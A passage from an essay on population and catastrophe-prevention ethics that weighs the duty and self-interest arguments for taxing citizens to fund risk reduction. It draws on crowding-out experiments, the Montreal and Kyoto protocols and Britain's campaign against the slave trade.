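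| Stakes-sensitivity principle | No clear verdict, because the sacrifice is not minor | No clear verdict |
| Future happiness justifies but doesn't require | May pay or refuse | May pay or refuse |
| The weightiest individual claim usually comes first | May refuse, unless the numbers are large enough | Should probably refuse, with the same exception |
| Moral reasons always win | Must pay | Must follow its strongest duty, which may be to its citizens |
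| Sidgwick's dualism | Reason gives no answer | Doesn't apply, unless officials' own interests are at stake |
| Rough comparability | Should pay | Probably should pay, unless its duties to citizens are exceptionally strong |
| No further "ought" | Morally ought to pay, prudentially ought to refuse | Morality and the national interest may differ, with no further verdict |
| Morality can lose | Should probably pay, given the number of lives | Officials can't cite their own interests, but other reasons may count |
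| Morality as mutual advantage | Should refuse | Should refuse, because every citizen would lose |
| Fairness to all possible future selves | Must negotiate a fair share | Must negotiate a fair share |

The verdicts change most for positions based on the agent's own life. A minister who votes for the tax gives up only her own $500,000, while 100 million people pay theirs. Like the bystander who can save either you or two strangers, she can't appeal to a personal point of view to explain why she favours her own voters. If she puts them first, it must be because she has a duty to them, as a parent has a duty to a child. The conflict is then between two duties, and Sidgwick's dualism doesn't describe it. The minister's self-interest might be in winning the next election, which hardly anyone would count as a good reason to let a catastrophe happen.

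A government can also change the probability of catastrophe by more than one citizen can. On the figures used here, the whole programme cuts the chance of human extinction by one in 1,000, while one citizen's payment cuts it by one in 100 billion. Greaves and MacAskill note that it isn't fanatical to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles. Someone who distrusts arguments from tiny probabilities could therefore refuse to donate and still think the government should act.

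According to Thomas Nagel, public morality gives more weight to consequences than private morality does. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because more is usually at stake in public decisions. That supports taxing people for protection they would not buy themselves, but citizens keep their prerogatives. A citizen may give away everything she owns because she can waive her own permission to keep it. A majority that votes for the tax can't waive that permission for those who vote against it, so the government needs a stronger justification for taking half of their income than a volunteer needs for giving away half of her own. Wartime conscription suggests that such a justification can exist, though usually when the danger is close and threatens those conscripted.

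## Whether the two arguments strengthen or weaken each other

A government that wants to tax people for a precaution has to win their support. If the programme costs $5,000 a head, its campaigners can truthfully say both that the country has a duty to build it and that its citizens would gain. Haller expected the argument from self-interest to convince people who had not accepted the ethical one. But using both arguments can go wrong, because they may rest on the same doubtful premise, talk of self-interest may weaken people's moral motives, and voters who agree at one price may disagree at another.

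### Independent arguments and shared premises

Suppose each argument alone would persuade half the voters. If accepting one makes a voter neither more nor less likely to accept the other, a quarter reject both, so together the arguments persuade three quarters. If the same voters accept both, the total stays at half. Together they would persuade everyone only if, as Haller hoped, everyone who rejected the argument from duty accepted the one from self-interest.

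An argument can win more voters without making the conclusion more likely to be true. A second report of a burglary adds evidence if it comes from another witness, but not if both people read about it in the same newspaper. Suppose both arguments need the premise that the programme works, which has a 70% chance of being true, and each also needs a premise of its own with an 80% chance. Each argument then has a 56% chance of being sound. If the premises are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one argument is sound. Someone who overlooked the shared premise would put it at 81%. Adding more arguments that need the shared premise could never raise the chance above 70%.

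| Premise | Does duty need it? | Does self-interest need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is credible | Yes | Yes |
| The programme works and brings no comparable danger | Yes | Yes |
| We have a moral reason to protect others | Yes | No |
| The payers may still be alive when the disaster comes | No | Yes |
| The protection is worth more to the payers than it costs | No | Yes |

The two arguments share only their factual premises, which sceptics tend to attack first. A voter who thinks the virus laboratory is perfectly safe will reject both arguments, so campaigners can't win her over by switching from one to the other.

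A doubt about a shared premise can still damage the argument from self-interest more than the argument from duty. Suppose the programme turns out to be only a twentieth as effective as its designers thought. The protection is then worth $2,500 to each citizen, so a selfish citizen would refuse to pay $5,000 for it. But someone who thinks that one such disaster in a thousand would end humanity, and that 100 trillion future people are at stake, would still expect the programme to save lives at about $10,000 each, so for that person the duty would still hold.

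### The price limit that self-interest sets

Both arguments support the programme if it costs less than about $50,000 per person. Above that, national self-interest no longer justifies it, but a duty to avoid catastrophe whatever the cost still does. Campaigners can use both arguments without contradicting themselves, as long as they don't claim that the programme serves the national interest whatever it costs. A doctor can likewise tell a smoker to stop for his children's sake and add that he will live longer himself.

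Appealing to self-interest can weaken the campaigners' case later. Suppose they tell everyone that the programme costs $5,000, a tenth of what it is worth, and the price then rises to $60,000. Voters who supported it as a bargain would have a reason to withdraw, and opponents could quote the campaigners' own figures against them. The campaigners could fall back on duty, but people might reasonably ask why they had not mentioned it before. For some dangers, self-interest works against the campaigners from the start. In Bostrom's model of superintelligent AI, for example, it often favours taking the risk.

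### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, because his motive is profit. Kant therefore thought his honesty had no moral worth.

A citizen who votes for the programme only to protect herself resembles the shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business. Her vote counts as much as anyone's, so campaigners who only want to prevent the disaster may not care why she casts it. But her motive affects what she will do when circumstances change. The shopkeeper has no business reason to be honest with a tourist who will never return or complain, and the citizen has no selfish reason to support the programme once it costs more than it is worth to her, or to pay the tax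 if she can safely evade it.

A self-interested reason can crowd out a moral one, weakening the moral motive in people who already had it. Campaigners might accept unreliable supporters if they kept all the reliable ones, but crowding out might drive some of those away. The two arguments together do worse than the moral argument alone if they put off more people than they win over.

### Experiments on crowding out

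*Advertising Energy Saving Programs* (Schwartz, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) cites a Swiss study of the effect of money, rather than arguments, in which Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked people about plans for a nuclear waste repository nearby. Support for the plans fell from 50.8% without compensation to 24.6% when compensation was offered. One explanation is that people who receive a reward for something they would have done anyway begin to see the reward as their reason. But the offer may also have looked like a bribe, or made people believe the repository was more dangerous than they had thought.

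Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*, tested the effect of mentioning money without offering any. They asked 98 Dutch drivers to imagine a sign at a petrol station urging them to check their tyre pressure. Some read that this would save money, others that it would protect the environment. Drivers expected to feel slightly better about complying with the environmental sign (5.66 on a seven-point scale) than with the financial one (5.15), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06, effect size 0.35 standard deviations). The same drivers had rated a cut in fuel costs as slightly more worthwhile than an equal cut in emissions. They seem to have valued saving money but disliked thinking of it as their reason for acting.

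In a second study, 51 psychology students compared the two signs directly, and most leaned towards the environmental one. Their average rating was 5.07 on a scale where 4 meant no preference. Bolderdijk and colleagues report an effect size of 1.49, but dividing the difference from 4 by the standard deviation gives 0.74, which is still large. The preference was stronger among students who had just circled words such as "I" and "my" in a story, which fits the idea that people want to see themselves as "green" rather than "greedy".

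The third study took place at a petrol station in Virginia, where the researchers put up signs offering coupons for a free tyre check and counted the coupons customers took over 22 days.

| Reason on the sign | Coupons taken | Estimated share of those who noticed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | 8.7% |
| No special reason | 7 | 5.5% |
| Safety | 5 | 4.0% |
| Money | 0 | 0% |

The money sign did significantly worse than both the environmental sign and the one that gave no special reason. But only 23 people took coupons, and the signs had different pictures as well as different words. The environmental sign didn't do significantly better than the plain one. So the study suggests that mentioning money can put people off, but gives much weaker evidence that mentioning the environment attracts them.

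A motive can also affect how people behave in other situations. In two earlier experiments, which Bolderdijk and colleagues mention, psychologists gave people information about car-sharing and then watched whether they recycled. People who had read about its environmental benefits recycled more than a control group. Those who had read about its financial benefits did not, and in the second experiment neither did those who had read about both. The financial reasons seem to have cancelled the extra recycling that environmental reasons produced on their own, but they didn't make people recycle less than usual.

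Schwartz and colleagues' own experiment is closest to the choice campaigners face, because it compared each argument alone with the two combined. They showed 1,172 American electricity customers an advertisement for an energy-saving programme that emphasised a lower bill, a smaller environmental impact or both, and asked them to rate their willingness to enrol from 1 to 8.

| Emphasis | Average willingness to enrol | People who gave environmental reasons | People who gave financial reasons |
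|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 6.16 | 24.2% | 41.3% |
| Money | 5.74 | 12.2% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.89 | 16.7% | 43.5% |

Mentioning financial savings in the environmental advertisement lowered willingness by about a quarter of a point, a small but statistically significant effect of 0.17 standard deviations. People gave financial reasons about equally often whichever advertisement they had read, presumably because everyone knows that saving energy saves money. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that advertisers should mention the environment and perhaps leave out the savings.

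Their results are discouraging for Haller's strategy. If appeals to self-interest work on people who are unmoved by ethics, politically conservative participants, who tend to worry less about the climate, should prefer the financial advertisement. They rated the financial and combined advertisements 5.72 each and the environmental one 5.88. These differences weren't significant, and only 232 participants were conservative, but no political group was more willing to enrol when the advertisement emphasised money.

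The experiment has important limits. It recorded only what people said they would do, and every advertisement gave some reason for saving energy, so the environmental one may have raised willingness without the others lowering it. Steinhorst and Klöckner (2018), in *Effects of Monetary Versus Environmental Information Framing*, add that even where financial incentives reduce environmentally friendly behaviour, it is unclear whether they undermine the motive behind it. Other psychologists have since had some success with appeals to self-interest. In three studies, messages about large savings, such as half of an energy bill, encouraged people to save energy and use public transport. This fits Bolderdijk and colleagues' suggestion that such appeals may work when the gain is substantial and people didn't already know about it.

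### From tyre pressure to catastrophe

A tyre check saves so little money that doing it for that reason may seem petty, but few people would feel ashamed of wanting to survive an epidemic. The closest comparison in these experiments is probably the safety sign, which appealed to drivers' concern for their own lives. Customers took five coupons from it, seven from the plain sign and none from the money sign. The difference between five and seven is too small to mean much, but nothing here suggests that appeals to survival put people off as appeals to saving money do.

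The programme also depends on a vote and a tax, whereas customers at a petrol station each decide for themselves. Once the tax is law, a citizen must pay whether her motive is strong or weak. Crowding out then matters mainly before the vote and whenever an election could reverse the result. It matters more for precautions that rely on volunteers, and for later measures that don't benefit the people paying for them. If the recycling result carries over, someone who has supported the programme purely for her own safety may be no more willing than before to pay for a refuge.

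Together, the experiments give campaigners a reason not to add small financial benefits to a moral appeal, but they are weak evidence against truthfully telling people that a precaution would substantially reduce their own risk of death.

### The argument that longtermism overshoots

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for preferring the argument from self-interest. Longtermists often argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes because it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots", because it would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. A democratic government that acted on it would lose most of its supporters, and then power.

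They recommend that longtermists campaign only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, one that counts whatever citizens would willingly pay to uphold their moral commitments. They want longtermists to do the same in private, because other citizens may otherwise suspect them of planning heavier burdens and refuse to work with them. This is good advice, but it concerns what a government can do with its voters' consent. It doesn't show that the duty is less demanding than longtermists think.

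Shulman and Thornley also rely on duty more than their calculations suggest. Because of the free-rider problem, few people have a selfish reason to campaign for a safer world, so Shulman and Thornley expect the campaigners to be people who care about others. Their plan would use duty to motivate campaigners and self-interest to persuade voters, so the two arguments can help each other even if nobody is moved by both.

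They claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a policy based on longtermism. The measures that reduce the risk most, such as AI safety research and better laboratory security, already pass a cost-benefit test, they argue, and each further measure achieves less because earlier ones have removed part of the risk. To illustrate the second point, they suppose a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a network for detecting pathogens would halve the second. Whichever measure the government funds first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25.

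If only one of these measures passed a cost-benefit test, the government would still get two thirds of the available reduction in risk, but the remaining risk would be 0.5% instead of 0.25%. With 100 trillion future people at stake, that difference amounts to 250 billion expected lives. So someone who accepts the longtermist premise can't treat the other third of the reduction as negligible just because it is the smaller part.

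Returns also don't have to diminish. A network that detects a new virus may achieve little until factories can produce a vaccine quickly, in which case the second measure adds more than the first. And some precautions consist mainly of waiting. In the earlier example of an AI whose risk falls each year from 50%, people now alive do best to launch it once the risk reaches about 19%, but counting a trillion future people lowers that to about 1%. Self-interest therefore justifies less than two thirds of the reduction in risk that counting future people would.

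Shulman and Thornley argue for "almost as much" but do not measure it. Their claim is plausible for vaccines, laboratory rules and research, on which governments have spent little compared with the stakes. It is doubtful for threats that people could reduce much further only by giving up something they want.

### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

Two treaties on threats Haller discussed offer some evidence about which argument moves governments. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, many rich countries agreed to limit greenhouse gases. The United States led the effort for the first and rejected the second. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that in both cases the United States acted mainly on what it saw as its own costs and benefits.

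For Montreal, the EPA made these estimates of the effects on the United States, in 1985 dollars:

| | If all parties comply | If the United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $3,575 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $170 | $65 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about strict controls until the president's economic advisers concluded that the benefits far outweighed the costs. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously. On these figures, the free-rider problem hardly arose for Americans, because they would have gained even if no other country had acted.

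Prominent analyses suggested that the United States would lose from the Kyoto Protocol even if every country complied. When President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, he cited harm to the American economy and a 95–0 vote in the Senate. Sunstein argues that Republican and Democratic officials believed Kyoto was a bad deal, though he doesn't endorse the figures and thinks a better-designed climate agreement would be in the world's interest. He also notes that several European governments resisted controls on ozone-destroying chemicals, which their companies exported, but later supported Kyoto. If some countries were simply more moral than others, we would expect the same ones to lead both times.

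Other differences between the treaties may explain part of the result. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and most people could give up aerosol sprays without much trouble. American companies were also developing substitutes for the banned chemicals and stood to gain from selling them abroad. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein plays down important differences between the two problems and trusts cost-benefit analysis too much.

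Even the Montreal figures go beyond pure self-interest, because they include deaths up to 2165, long after everyone who voted for the treaty would have died. Sunstein concedes that the low discount rate behind them suggests some altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. So the calculation that persuaded the government already included a moral judgement, which was easier to accept because the price was so low.

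### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a strong counterexample to the view that countries make large sacrifices only for their own benefit. Britain abolished its own trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop everyone else's. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort and that it cost 1.78% of national income a year, or slightly more than one year's income in total. In the very rich country imagined earlier, where output is $100,000 a head, the programme would cost half a year's income if its price were $50,000 a head and five years' income if it were $500,000. Britain's total cost falls between the two, although it was spread over a much longer period.

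Most of the cost was lost business. The naval, legal and diplomatic effort cost only 0.05% of national income a year, while giving up the slave trade and the sale of supplies to slave traders cost 0.55%. People may tolerate losing profits they might have made more easily than paying a tax. But many Britons knew they were paying. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners and expected this to require a 4% rise in taxes for ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols.

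But the abolitionists had motives besides concern for Africans. Kaufmann and Pape trace the movement largely to Protestants outside the established Church, who saw slavery as part of a corruption that also oppressed them at home. Many of them believed that God punished nations as well as individuals. When James Stephen asked in 1807 why England faced war and possible revolution, he told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of God's anger. His argument for avoiding a national catastrophe appealed to the nation's interest as well as its conscience. Their fear for the country doesn't seem to have crowded out the abolitionists' moral conviction, since the campaign lasted for decades.

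Moral conviction alone would not have been enough to bring about abolition. By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the history of abolition, describes the same gap between horror at the slave trade and failure to act. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the abolitionists' success mainly to domestic politics. Their religious supporters made up about 21% of the electorate after 1832 and often held the balance between the two main parties, so politicians with other priorities had to make concessions to them.

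Their support also had a limit. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year more for sugar because import duties protected sugar grown by free labour. Parliament then equalised the duties, although this helped the slave plantations of Cuba and Brazil. Britain kept up its naval patrols, but its opposition to slavery depended on the cost.

Kaufmann and Pape chose this campaign because it was the most expensive they could find, so it shows what is possible rather than what is likely. They suspect that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough by itself to sustain such sacrifices. A duty to distant generations may be even less likely to motivate them, since the abolitionists were helping people who already existed and whom their own country had been harming. Because their country had been causing harm, the campaign is a better precedent for closing a dangerous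 laboratory than for building a refuge.

### When each argument should lead

Campaigners should appeal to self-interest only when that argument holds for the people they are addressing. If the cost is $5,000 per person, they can start with the protection each citizen gets and appeal to duty to inspire volunteers. At $500,000, the self-interest calculation is their opponents' best argument, so campaigners have to rely on duty and say how much they think it can demand.

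| Situation | Argument to lead with | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is close, and the payers gain more than they spend | Self-interest | Support disappears if the price rises |
| People act voluntarily and save only a little money | Duty | Mentioning the savings makes the act seem petty |
| The disaster would come after the payers have died | Duty | Voters see through a forced appeal to their own interests |
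| The precaution costs more than it is worth to the payers | Duty, with a stated limit | "Whatever the cost" frightens voters away |
| The danger comes with benefits that the payers want | Duty, especially the wrong of imposing risks without consent | A calculation of self-interest may favour the gamble |
| The audience doubts the threat or the remedy | Neither, until there is better evidence | Both arguments fail on the same premise |
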